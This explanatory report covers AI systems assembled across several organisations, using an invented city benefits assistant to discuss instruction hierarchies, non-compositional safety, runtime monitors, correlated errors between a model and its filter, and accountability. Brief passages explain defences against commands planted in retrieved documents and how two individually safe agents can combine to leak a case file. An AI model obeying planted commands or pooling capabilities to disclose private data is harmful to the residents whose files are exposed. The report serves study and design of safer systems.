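# AI systems assembled from several organisations' parts: tracing what shapes their behaviour and sharing the evidence

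## How AI systems are assembled from several organisations' parts

An AI system that looks like one product is usually built by several organisations. One company trains a language model, the program that produces the text. Another runs the model on its computers, a third builds an application around it, and the firm or public agency whose name users see adds its own documents and settings. Researchers call this network of suppliers an AI supply chain. In *AI Supply Chains* (2025), Hopkins, Cen and colleagues judge that most modern AI systems are built this way.

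In the early years of machine learning, a single organisation, often a single researcher, collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Data was among the first things developers outsourced, through open collections such as ImageNet and paid labelling services such as Mechanical Turk. Methods for adapting an existing model to a new task developed in parallel, and after 2022 general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini made it cheap to build on someone else's work. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the model, the app's maker adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data, which makes four contributors, not counting whoever supplies the computers. They regard this division of labour as a sign of a maturing industry, since specialists do the work more cheaply. But when the app gets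 something wrong, no contributor can see the whole system.

### The parties and their parts

The *developer* trains the underlying model. The *host* runs that model on its computers and answers requests to it. The *integrator* builds an application on someone else's model, and the *deployer* puts the application to use and is accountable to the people affected. The *wrapper* is everything the integrator adds around the model (prompts, filters, memory, tools, the user interface). It includes the *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's words and that the user usually doesn't see.

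In an invented example, a city agency that pays housing benefits offers residents an online assistant. The agency is the deployer. It bought the assistant from a software vendor, the integrator. The vendor built the assistant on a developer's model and rents access to that model from a cloud host.

One company can do several of these jobs. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, divide the field slightly differently, into providers of infrastructure, data and models; intermediaries; user-facing firms; and users, but they too stress that an actor may hold more than one role. OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT. Microsoft sells its own AI products to office workers and also gives other companies access to OpenAI's models. ByteDance, for example, has used those models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to the dataset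 behind Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. If the city's host and developer were the same company, the city would have one fewer supplier to question, but problems could still arise separately in training the model and in running it.

The meaning of "component" shifts in a similar way. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the word for any element that shapes how a system behaves, and points out that one party's application is another party's component. Suppose the vendor rents its content filter from a fourth firm. The vendor treats the filter as a single part that returns "allow" or "block", while the fourth firm treats it as an application made up of a model, rules and a queue for human review.

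### One question on its way through

A resident types, "I started a part-time job last week. Do I lose my rent supplement?" Under the city's rules, she keeps it for now but must report the job within ten days.

The vendor's software first adds her earlier messages and her stored choice of language to her question. It also adds the settings that agency staff picked from a menu: plain language, no more than 120 words, and no estimates of amounts. An input filter strips out identity numbers and checks for abuse. The software then puts the vendor's system prompt at the top. In a step called retrieval, it searches the agency's document store for the passages closest to the question and pastes in the best matches.

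The whole bundle goes to the host as text. The host runs the model and sends its draft back to the vendor. The vendor's output filter removes anything resembling legal advice, and the software then lays out the reply with links and a heading. These steps take a few seconds. The entries below show what each organisation controls and can see, though a different contract could change some of them.

| Step | Who can change it | Who can see it |
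|---|---|---|
| Question, history and preferences | The resident; the vendor, which sets how much history goes along | The resident sees her own messages; the vendor and host receive all of it |
| Agency settings | The agency, within the vendor's menu | The agency and the vendor |
| Input filter and system prompt | The vendor | The vendor; the host receives the prompt but not the filter's rules |
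| Retrieved passages | The agency writes the documents; the vendor tunes the search | The agency knows its documents; the vendor knows which passages the search picked |
| Running the model | The host | The host |
| The model itself | The developer | The developer; everyone else sees only its outputs |
| Output filter and layout | The vendor | The vendor sees the draft and the reply; the agency and the resident see only the reply |

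Neumann and Singh write that each party can typically see and control only what it manages directly. The agency in this case might not know which company hosts the model. That company would then lie beyond the agency's accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain past which a party can no longer see who does what.

The host receives the full request but may be unable to tell who wrote which line, because the vendor's software has already merged the agency's settings with its own prompt. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, describes similar gaps on OpenAI's own service (OpenAI, 2025). A model there cannot know whether an end user exists apart from the customer's software, or what that user sees. Customers may send "assistant" messages that the model never produced, so a transcript of a request is weak evidence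 of what the model wrote earlier in the conversation. OpenAI may also insert its own messages, and customers may not know that these exist. Some models write hidden reasoning before an answer, and customers may receive only a summary of it or none at all.

An open model, whose internal parameters anyone can download, would help with only one row of the table. Neumann and Singh note that the software around such a model can stay as opaque as before.

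### Five kinds of change

Neumann and Singh sort what components do to the data, or to the model's behaviour, into five kinds of transformation. In the city's assistant they look like this:

- *Augmentative* transformations add information or abilities. The search that pastes in the rent-supplement rules is one.
- *Behavioural* transformations modify how the model processes what it receives. The developer's training does this, and so does the vendor's system prompt.
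- *End-user contextual* transformations bring in the individual, here the resident's language and her earlier messages.
- *Restrictive* transformations remove or suppress something, as when the output filter deletes a sentence that resembles legal advice.
- *Presentational* transformations alter format and layout, such as the heading and links in the reply.

The scheme sorts items by their effect, so it does not by itself identify who is responsible for them. Two different companies, for example, are responsible for the behavioural items above. A setting can also have an effect that nobody intended. If the model meets the 120-word limit by leaving out the ten-day deadline, the limit restricts content, even though it looks like a presentation setting on the agency's menu. Neumann and Singh add that the five kinds leave out much, including access controls, routing and caching. With caching,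 for example, the vendor's software could store last month's answer to a similar question and send it again, so the resident would get a reply without the model running.

### Whose instructions take precedence

By the time the request reaches the model it carries instructions from several parties, and these can conflict. The agency wants 120 words; the resident may ask for a full explanation. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source. The ranking in OpenAI's October 2025 edition runs, from the top:

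1. Root: rules in the Model Spec itself, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from customers who build on OpenAI's service.
4. User: instructions from the person using the application.
5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.
6. No authority: the model's own earlier messages, the output of tools, and quoted text.

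The vocabulary invites confusion. OpenAI's "developer" is its customer, and so corresponds to the integrator here, the city's vendor.

The model is supposed to gather every instruction that might apply and rank each one by where it appears. It should then set aside any instruction that conflicts with a higher-ranked one or that a later one of the same rank replaces. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the spirit of the higher instruction counts as well as its letter. So if the word limit is in the vendor's prompt, it overrides the resident's wish for detail.

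The city has no rank of its own in this list, so the authority of its text depends on where the vendor's software puts it. Settings that the software copies into the vendor's prompt get the vendor's authority. If the software puts the same text, unquoted, in the user's message (which OpenAI also describes as a catch-all for data), it ranks with the resident's own words. If the line "always mention the ten-day deadline" is in the agency's staff manual and reaches the model through the search tool, the model should treat it as information rather than an order, unless a higher instruction gives it authority. This last rule protects against strangers who plant commands in web pages and files, but it means that a choice in the vendor's code, which the agency probably never sees, can determine whether an agency instruction counts as an instruction.

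OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, most recently on 29 October 2026. That revision, described in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the text around five values but kept the hierarchy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", with the Model Spec still the only source of root rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets boundaries, customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

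All this describes how the models are meant to behave. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. The city can therefore hold the assistant to the ranking, but the ranking is poor evidence of what the model did with a particular request. Neumann and Singh even treat the chain of command as another component, because it too alters the outcome and makes it harder to trace which change of wording mattered.

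### How many chains, and how few suppliers

Cen and colleagues built the fullest public map of these dependencies. They started with 36 large model providers, searched Google for each one's partnerships and deals for every month from November 2022 to October 2026, and used a language model to extract the ties between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map contained 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. In a hand check of 50 extracted relationships, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and the sources for the other four could not be checked.

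The best-connected tenth of companies hold 80.0% of the ties between companies, and 84.6% of those that concern AI models. Cen and colleagues also ranked organisations by how far upstream they are as suppliers. Among the well-connected organisations, chip and computing firms ranked at the top and US federal agencies near the bottom. A city agency buying an AI system is similarly far downstream.

These figures count ties in public documents, not sales. Cen and colleagues think that weighting by revenue would probably show even more concentration. But the search started from 36 model providers, so it was bound to find them often, which exaggerates their place in the network. Cen and colleagues also report that concentration is rising even as more organisations join, but the evidence for this is mixed. The share of the top tenth fell during 2023 and has broadly climbed since. Another of their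 measures, the number of equal-sized companies that would give the same concentration, also rose, which points to a more even spread. The evidence that concentration is high is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is rising. Because the map counts ties and not deployed systems, it can't show exactly what share of systems were built by several organisations.

Concentration affects the city in two ways. A change to one popular model can alter thousands of applications at once, including those whose owners changed nothing. Small buyers also have little leverage. Hopkins and colleagues observe that large enterprise customers can exert notable influence over model and infrastructure providers. A single benefits office lacks that influence and has to rely on its vendor for most of what it learns about the model.

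### Chains that form while the system runs

So far, every question has followed the same route. The route can vary once the vendor turns the assistant into an agent, a system in which the model chooses and carries out steps on its own. Suppose the vendor adds a state-run benefits calculator, a translation service and an appointment booking system. The prompt now lists and describes these tools. The model produces a call to one of them, the software runs the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. In OpenAI's October 2025 edition, the model typically chooses which tool to use.

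Two residents who ask nearly the same question can then get answers from different sets of suppliers. One answer might use only the document search, while the other also uses the state's calculator and a translation firm. Systems without agents can branch too, as when a message is handled differently because a filter flagged it. Neumann and Singh expect agents to take this much further by finding and choosing services during a task, so that nobody sets the chain of suppliers beforehand. A provenance record, which lists a system's components and who supplied them, would have to cover each request separately. Mistakes can also do more harm when tools take actions. For example, an appointment that the agent cancels by mistake may be hard to get back.

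Suppose the reply tells the resident that she keeps her supplement but omits the ten-day deadline. She misses the deadline and loses a month's rent money. The search may not have found the passage about the deadline, the model may have dropped it to stay under 120 words, or the output filter may have deleted it as legal advice. The host may also have switched to a different version of the model the night before. The agency can see only its own settings and documents, and the reply. Whose controls caused the omission, and what must each party show the others to find out?

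## Why tests of the parts do not settle how the whole behaves

Suppose every company in the city's chain had tested its own part before the resident lost her rent money, and every part had passed. The vendor's search found the right passage for 98 of 100 sample questions. The developer's model wrote accurate summaries. The output filter removed legal advice and left ordinary information alone. The assistant could still drop the ten-day deadline. The passage about part-time work lists five conditions, too many for 120 words, so the model combines two of them in one sentence: "Report the job within ten days or you may lose your entitlement." The filter deletes that sentence because it reads like legal advice. No supplier's test included the sentence, because the model writes it only when it has to fit the passage found by the search within the word limit.

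*Composition* means joining components so that one works on another's output or several act on the same request. A property composes if the whole has it whenever all the parts do. Meeting a time limit nearly composes. If four steps run one after another and each takes at most a second, the reply takes at most four seconds. Accuracy and safety are harder because only some guarantees about them carry over from the parts to the whole, and much depends on whether the suppliers recorded the conditions under which they tested.

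### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues offer a way to state the problem exactly. They draw a supply chain as a directed graph, with a dot for every component and an arrow from each component to any other made with its help. A component's parents are the ones with arrows leading straight into it, and its ancestors are everything upstream. Each component also has a rule, *h*, that turns its parents into the component. If a firm fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples), *h* is the fine-tuning. Hopkins and colleagues apply the graph only to models and datasets, but prompts, filters and document stores fit in it just as well. In the city's graph, the developer's original model leads to the copy that the host runs. That copy, the vendor's prompt, the output filter and the agency's documents all lead to the assistant.

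They use the graph to define *non-modularity*. They contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with AI components, which blend like soup. For a fixed graph and one finished component, the chain is non-modular if two different sets of rules for that component and its ancestors would produce exactly the same behaviour. Nobody can then work back from the behaviour to the rules. The missing deadline fits this definition because a model that leaves out the deadline, followed by a filter that changes nothing, gives the same reply as a model that includes it, followed by a filter that deletes it.

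Taken literally, the definition is so broad that even addition counts as a soup, since five can come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3. But it does capture how little anyone can learn from the finished output alone. The vendor sees the draft before it reaches the filter, so it can tell the two explanations apart at once. Neumann and Singh borrow the soup comparison and add that some chains are more like a salad, from which an inspector can still pick out the ingredients.

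Suppose the organisation behind a component knows the component's ancestors up to *m* steps back, along with the arrows among them. Interactions between ancestors further back are *hidden interactions* for that organisation. The city's vendor knows about the host's copy of the model and the filter that it rents from a fourth firm, so *m* is 1. It doesn't know that the fourth firm built the filter on the same developer's model, which is two steps back. The vendor was paying for a second opinion on the model's drafts, but the filter's judgements were close to the model's own. Hopkins and colleagues give an example involving data. If a firm fine-tunes a model on examples that overlap with the model's original training data, the fine-tuned model may be overconfident on the overlapping material, and the firm won't know to watch for it.

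The definition of *dispersed control* assumes that each component belongs to a different organisation. Control over a component is *m*-dispersed if its ancestors within *m* steps could change in such a way that no adjustment to the component's own rule would restore its original behaviour. Suppose the host switches to a smaller version of the model, which tends to lose conditions near the end of long passages. The vendor can reverse the change if rewriting its prompt brings back the old answers. If no prompt works, it must persuade the host to change back or find another host. Whether a change can be reversed depends on what the downstream party can alter. The agency has only a short menu of settings, so it can reverse far less than the vendor can. Because the definition requires an exact match with the old behaviour, almost any model update would satisfy it. A benefits office would do better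 to ask only whether anyone downstream can get the deadlines back into the replies.

Graphs can also contain loops. If agency staff paste the assistant's answers into a page of frequently asked questions, and the search then indexes that page, an answer that omits a deadline becomes source material for later answers. Hopkins and colleagues describe a larger loop, in which a developer retrains its model on articles the model helped write, and text grows more uniform. They offer these ideas as a vocabulary and don't estimate how many real supply chains have hidden links or changes that nobody downstream can reverse.

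### Two harmless agents and a forbidden result

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) presents a proof about safety. It describes a system by its capabilities, such as querying a database or sending a message. Rules specify which capabilities, held together, yield which new ones. The closure of a set of capabilities is the original set plus everything gained by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

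The theorem is that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their union is not. The smallest case has three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't reach *f*, but the two agents together can.

In the city's system, let *u*₁ be reading residents' case files, *u*₂ sending e-mail to any address, and *f* disclosing a file to an outsider. The case-lookup agent can read files but can't send anything. The appointment service can e-mail anyone but can't read the files. A tester who examines them one at a time will pass both. Once the vendor connects them, they can disclose a file together, because the rule for *f* requires both *u*₁ and *u*₂. If every rule required only one capability, the pair could reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

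Spera's proof assumes that a system keeps every capability it gains, that the rules of combination are known and fixed, and that someone has listed the forbidden outcomes. It also treats each capability as either present or absent, but a language model often succeeds at a task on some attempts and fails on others. Spera shows how to update the calculation when a new tool adds a rule, but leaves the study of rules that work only some of the time to later research.

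The theorem also shows only that some pairs of safe agents are unsafe together. It gives no reason to think that most pairs are, or that the city's are. The logic isn't new, as Spera concedes. Security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine modest permissions into powerful ones. But the theorem does rule out the general inference that a system is safe because each part passed its tests. More careful testing of the same kind can't make that inference valid unless the tester bans one of the ingredients of an unsafe combination.

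To see how often "and" rules turn up, Spera examined 900 recorded runs from two public collections of tasks in which an AI agent uses several tools. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several others to be in place together. For example, comparing prices for a trip takes a flight search, a hotel search and the traveller's profile. A program identified these dependencies, and two people checked a tenth of the sample. Results for two further collections are pending. The figure measures how common these dependencies are, not how dangerous they are. They are normal and usually harmless, and Spera reports no safety incident among the runs.

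The same framework also provides a check that does work, using a list of the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these combinations. The list is compiled only once, which can take very long for a large system, but checking a new group against it is quick. In the city's case, the obstacle is that someone has to know the pooled capabilities, and the vendor, the operators of the state's benefits calculator and the translation firm each know only their own part's capabilities.

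*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a compliance assistant that was right 87.4% of the time with all its layers in place. Accuracy fell by 12 to 25 percentage points when any one of four layers was missing. The paper concludes that reliability belongs to the composition and not to the components, but these results do not establish this, because the same drops would appear if each layer improved accuracy without affecting the others. Detecting an interaction would require removing layers two at a time and comparing the loss with the sum of the single losses.

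### When the customer retrains the model

A part can also lose a property after it leaves the supplier. In a case study by Hopkins and colleagues, a developer trains a base model so that its output barely depends on a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, once certain other facts are fixed. A customer then fine-tunes the model and wants a fairness property of its own, for a different attribute.

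In their mathematical version, the customer keeps the features that the base model computes and learns a new set of weights, *r*, for combining them. Write ε(up) for how far the base model falls short of the developer's constraint, ε(down) for how far the customer's model falls short of that same constraint, and η for how far the customer's model falls short of the customer's own. Under some technical conditions,

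*C*₁ × ε(down) / ε(up) ≤ size of *r* ≤ *C*₂ × η

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ depend on the models and the types of constraint. Nothing here stops the customer from undoing the developer's constraint, which means letting ε(down) grow. But as it grows, the lower limit on the weights rises. A customer that is strict about its own constraint keeps η small, and that brings the upper limit down. The customer has less and less room between the two limits, and has to give up some accuracy or some of its own fairness aim.

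Hopkins and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image classifiers using Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. The models had to name the type of bird. The background served as the sensitive attribute, because water birds mostly appear on water and a model can rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers trained the base models with a fairness penalty of varying strength, under one of three standard definitions of fairness, and then applied separate fairness penalties during fine-tuning. The stronger the penalty on the base model, the worse the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness after fine-tuning. The fairness definition used for the base model affected this trade-off more than the one chosen for fine-tuning.

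A developer's fairness test report therefore covers only the model as the developer released it, and a vendor that fine-tunes the model can't rely on the report. The developer's choice can still affect the model after the property it produced is gone. Hopkins and colleagues point out that testers can detect this effect only by measuring several properties together. If the city's vendor found it oddly hard to make the assistant both accurate and even-handed, the reason might be a constraint from the original training that tests for it no longer detect.

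They also stress that the result is not an argument against fairness constraints, since leaving one out is also a design choice with its own effects. The evidence is limited because the experiments used small image classifiers and the theorem covers only fine-tuning that reweights existing features. Many vendors adapt a large language model only with a prompt, and the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

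### Guarantees that do carry over

Other guarantees still hold when parts are combined. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) discusses monitors, small programs that watch an agent as it runs and block certain events. If no two monitors watch the same kind of event, running them side by side enforces all their rules. The proof is a standard one from computer science. In the city's system, one monitor could block the cancellation of any appointment that the resident hasn't confirmed, while another blocks identity numbers in outgoing text.

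When monitors share events, they have to be analysed together, and in the general case the work can grow exponentially. For example, a legal-advice filter and a rule that every answer about new jobs must mention the deadline both act on the same sentence.

Ng and colleagues' result is compatible with Spera's, because the monitors together enforce only their separate rules. The rule "Never send a case file to an outsider" applies to the combination of reading and sending. If one monitor checks only reading and another checks only sending, they can't enforce this rule unless one of them blocks all reading or all sending.

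Keeping the parts' records separate isn't quite enough either. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must prove that each action complies with an agreement before the action can run. In its example of a payment module and a booking module, a merchant may charge for an earlier purchase while the booking module is running, so money can move even though nobody is using the payment module. The framework therefore requires a description of what may happen to each module while it is idle. The separate proofs remain usable as long as the other modules and the outside world stay within those descriptions.

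Reliability figures for the parts can also put limits on the reliability of the whole. Suppose a request passes through ten components, each of which works on 99% of requests, and succeeds only if all ten work. If the failures are independent, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If we don't know how the failures are related, the success rate could be anywhere from 90%, when each component fails on a different 1% of requests, to 99%, when all ten fail on the same 1%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the general rule, a classical result in probability. With success rates written as fractions, a system of *m* components succeeds at least as often as the sum of their rates minus (*m* − 1), and never more often than its least reliable component.

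For ten components at 99%, the independence assumption hardly matters, since it gives 90.4% and the guaranteed minimum is 90%. It matters more when the components are weaker. For ten components at 90%, independence would give 35%, but the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Dependence between components matters much more when one is there to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored the results by fixed rules, not by a model. When both agents ran the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Giving the second agent a different model reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing that model from another vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

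This matters for the vendor's rented filter, which shares a base model with the assistant. Suppose the assistant and the filter each get 10% of replies wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of replies. With a 90% overlap, both would be wrong on about 9.5%, and the filter would catch almost none of the assistant's errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that overlap figures shift with the error rates, so this example is an illustration, not a forecast.

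Testing more combinations of stages can narrow the range of possible success rates for the whole system. For a four-stage system, Bhardwaj and colleagues used results from single stages and pairs of stages to calculate a guaranteed minimum success rate of 24.55%. Adding results for groups of three raised that minimum to 41.16%. The calculation requires results for several stages on the same tasks, so nobody can do it if four companies each test on their own sample and publish only one percentage.

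### When the inputs change, so does the error rate

All these calculations need each component's success rate inside the finished system, which may differ from the rate on a supplier's test report. Suppose the developer measured 99% on complete passages, but the vendor's search cuts long documents into short pieces, and the deadline is sometimes in the next piece. The model's rate on such input might be 80%. With nine other components still at 99%, the system's guaranteed minimum success rate falls from 90% to 71%, and its maximum from 99% to 80%. The model is unchanged and the formula is still correct. The mistake was to use a rate measured on complete passages for documents cut into pieces.

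Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore limit every reliability certificate to a specific mix of tasks, set of model versions and arrangement of parts. A change to any of these, such as a surge of questions about a new benefit or an update by the host, requires a new measurement. Testing a component inside the system is the direct way to learn how it performs on the inputs it receives from other parts.

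### Writing down what each part relies on

An older engineering method for handling this is the assume-guarantee contract. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, define it as a set of assumptions about a component's surroundings, paired with guarantees about the component's behaviour that hold if the assumptions do. For the city's search tool, the assumptions might be that every document is plain text and that each rule fits within a single passage. The guarantee might be that the right passage is among the top five for 98% of questions. Šljivo and colleagues distinguish strong contracts, which must hold wherever the component is used, from weak ones, which cover particular settings. They accept that formal language cannot capture everything relevant to safety, so some assumptions stay in ordinary prose.

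With contracts in hand, composition becomes something people can check. Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for joining two agents:

- The output of one must be of a type that the other accepts.
- What the first guarantees, together with any conditions on the handover, must satisfy what the second assumes.
- Nothing that the first may do can be something that the second prohibits.
- If the first recovers from an error, its output must still satisfy the second's assumptions.

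The city's assistant fails the third condition. The vendor's prompt allows the model to warn a resident that she may lose her supplement if a report is late, but the filter blocks such warnings. Someone could have found this conflict without any tests by comparing the two contracts before the launch.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that safety exists only for the whole system, including people and institutions, and that claims about a component without a context of use are "merely technical artifice". The car industry supplies that context as a written assumption about how the component will be used.

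Suppliers of car parts often don't know which vehicle will use them. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows a supplier to develop such a part as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes the safety requirements for the part and the design of the system around it, which a carmaker would otherwise have specified, then develops and tests the part against those assumptions. Whoever later builds the part into a vehicle must establish that the assumptions hold there. Šljivo and colleagues tried this on software that moves a construction machine's lifting arm to a preset position, which they developed once for two different machines. They think the standard makes clear what information must be exchanged, but gives too little guidance on how to record and check the assumptions.

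Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) lists what the supplier hands over. This includes assumptions about use, such as timing limits and the safety mechanisms that the vehicle must have elsewhere, and about the environment, such as interfaces and electrical characteristics. The supplier also provides analyses of how the part can fail and a safety manual on how the carmaker must integrate, configure, test and validate it. The chipmaker Renesas also lists a development interface agreement, in which customer and supplier settle who does which part of the safety work and which documents each will give the other. The city and its vendor have no comparable agreement.

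Carmakers still test the whole, even with all this paperwork. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes network software that HCC Embedded built as separate elements so that customers can combine the modules they need. Tailoring the chosen modules leads to a new set of tests, matched to the new requirements and assumptions. *Safety Element out of Context* (2012) lists dividing safety tasks among carmakers, their suppliers and chipmakers as one of the challenges in applying the standard.

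A developer could write a safety manual for a language model, but its assumptions would be harder to check than those for an electronic part. An electronic part's inputs have ranges and units, so a voltage is either within limits or not. A language model accepts any text, and deciding whether a retrieved passage "contains the complete rule" takes a person who knows the rule, or another model that may be wrong. A general-purpose model also has thousands of possible uses, so its developer cannot assume a context for each. Weak contracts, in Šljivo and colleagues' sense, would suit it better. For example, the developer might guarantee a certain accuracy only for summaries of up to three pages in six named languages.

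### Testing the model and testing the application

Neumann and Singh find that current audits of language models fall into two groups. Some test the model itself, usually on standard sets of questions, or vary one component while keeping the rest fixed. Others test a finished application without examining what is inside. In the city's case, the tests would differ as follows.

| Test | What it can find | What it misses |
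|---|---|---|
| The model alone, on standard questions | Whether the model summarises rules accurately, and how it compares with other models | The effects of the word limit, the retrieved passages and the filter |
| One component, with the rest held fixed | Which sentences the filter deletes from a sample | Sentences that appear only when the model is short of words |
| The whole application, on residents' questions | That some replies lack the deadline | Which part dropped it, and any question or route that nobody tried |

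Neumann and Singh give the example of an invented support chatbot for employees. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the person's recent messages about project deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined messages as a mental health crisis. A language model then writes a reply to suit the crisis plan, and a passing remark becomes a high-priority case with a formal report. The outside service might do well when tested on single messages and still misclassify this one, because the database has changed what the service receives.

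In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched a pilot to test whole applications. It paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the application had to be live or about to go live, the tester had to be an outside party, and the test had to cover the application and not just the model. The foundation gives two reasons why testing the model is not enough. The standard depends on context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. Real applications also connect models to existing data and processes, which can also fail.

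The pilot found that risks often depend on the industry, use case, culture, language and organisation, according to TechNode Global. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For the city, this means that someone who knows the rent-supplement rules should write the questions and read the answers. A tester without that knowledge would see a clear, polite and accurate reply and pass it. The pilot is weaker evidence on how much model tests miss, because its organisers already believed that such tests were not enough and set out to gather practical experience rather than do new research.

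Ng and colleagues reviewed 52 publicly reported failures of AI agents and language models from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that in 40 of them, a working layer around the model, such as a filter, a permission check or a monitor, would have prevented the failure completely. Testing the model alone would not show whether such a layer exists or works. Ng and colleagues made these judgements in hindsight from public reports, and present them as a recurring pattern, not as proof of the cause in each case.

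Testing the whole application also leaves gaps. Neumann and Singh observe that developers usually test for the uses they expect, and may overlook interactions with other companies' systems that they don't know about. This is worse when an agent picks its own tools, because testing one route reveals little about the others. A sample can also miss rare failures. If the agency put 300 randomly chosen questions about new jobs through the assistant and every reply mentioned the deadline, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at the usual 95% confidence level). With 20,000 such questions a year, up to 200 residents would not be told about the deadline. If six of the 300 replies lacked the deadline, the agency would know that it had a problem but not which component caused it. To find out, it would need the drafts from before the filter, which only the vendor can see, or a rerun of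 the same questions with one component changed.

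## Control, cause and responsibility told apart

Suppose the vendor hands over the drafts, and they show that the output filter deleted the sentence about the ten-day deadline. The agency now knows which component caused the omission, but it can't change the filter, which the vendor rents from a fourth firm. The resident who lost a month's rent money will complain to the agency, because the agency's name is on the website. Asking whose part was at fault combines four questions that have different answers.

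A party has *control* over a component if it can change it. It has *visibility* if it can inspect the component or its inputs and outputs. It is a *cause* of an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the party acted differently and everything else stayed the same. It has *responsibility* for an outcome if it must explain the outcome to someone entitled to ask, and either put it right or accept the consequences.

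The first three are matters of fact. Responsibility also depends on roles, promises and law. Cause and responsibility are harder to separate when the complaint is about something a party failed to do, because people usually count an omission as a cause only if they already think the party should have acted. A warning from the host about the deadline would have saved the resident money, but nobody would list the host's silence among the causes, because nobody expected a cloud company to warn her.

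In the city's assistant, any two of the four can come apart:

- **Control and visibility.** The agency sets the 120-word limit but never sees the drafts that the model writes under it. The vendor can read every passage that the search picks but can't rewrite the city's rules.
- **Control and cause.** If the model is open and the host runs its own downloaded copy, the developer's training may have produced the habit of dropping conditions, yet the developer can't alter that copy. The filter's owner can rewrite the filter at any time, but if the draft never contained the deadline, the filter made no difference.
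- **Control and responsibility.** The agency answers to the resident for a sentence that the filter deleted, and it has no access to the filter.
- **Visibility and cause.** A clerk who squeezed five conditions into one long passage, years before the assistant existed, contributed to the omission without seeing any of it. The vendor can see the omission even when the host caused it by switching models.
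- **Visibility and responsibility.** The host receives each question and returns each draft, so it could in principle spot a missing deadline, but checking rent rules isn't its job. It is the agency's job, and the agency sees only the reply.
- **Cause and responsibility.** The resident chose to read her answers in Spanish, which usually needs more words than English, and the deadline no longer fitted. Her choice made a difference, but nobody would hold her answerable for it.

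### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to assign responsibility for it to any one of them. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) traces this problem to work by Dennis Thompson in 1980 and Helen Nissenbaum in 1996. Nissenbaum pointed out that computer systems make it worse, because groups or whole organisations produce them and often build in modules from elsewhere. She also observed that software companies claimed strong ownership rights over their programs while refusing, as far as they could, to accept responsibility for what the programs did.

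Cobbe and colleagues argue that online services have changed the problem. In the 1990s, a firm that built someone else's module into its product could treat the result as a single finished product. But the supplier of an AI service keeps running its component and can change it after the customer has built on it. Standard contracts often reserve the supplier's right to alter or withdraw the service and disclaim liability for what happens through its use, so the supplier keeps control while passing on much of the responsibility.

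Their vocabulary differs slightly from the one used here. They use "responsibility" for who did which part, and "accountability" for an arrangement in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, that can impose consequences. They want to establish who did what before holding anyone to account, because holding the wrong party to account defeats the purpose. They also reject the idea that every contributor is equally involved, because some companies in a chain supply only support services that don't meaningfully affect the outcome.

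The involvement of several organisations is therefore a weaker excuse than it seems. It makes causes hard to trace, but a party can be answerable because of its role while the cause is still unknown. The agency took on the job of telling residents the rules, so it owes this resident an explanation whichever component left out the deadline. It may be unable to give her one because it can't see which component did so.

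### The accountability horizon

The term "accountability horizon" comes from Cobbe and colleagues. They say a company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn, but may know nothing beyond that. The limit applies in both directions. The agency can't see how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know that a benefits office uses the model to explain deadlines.

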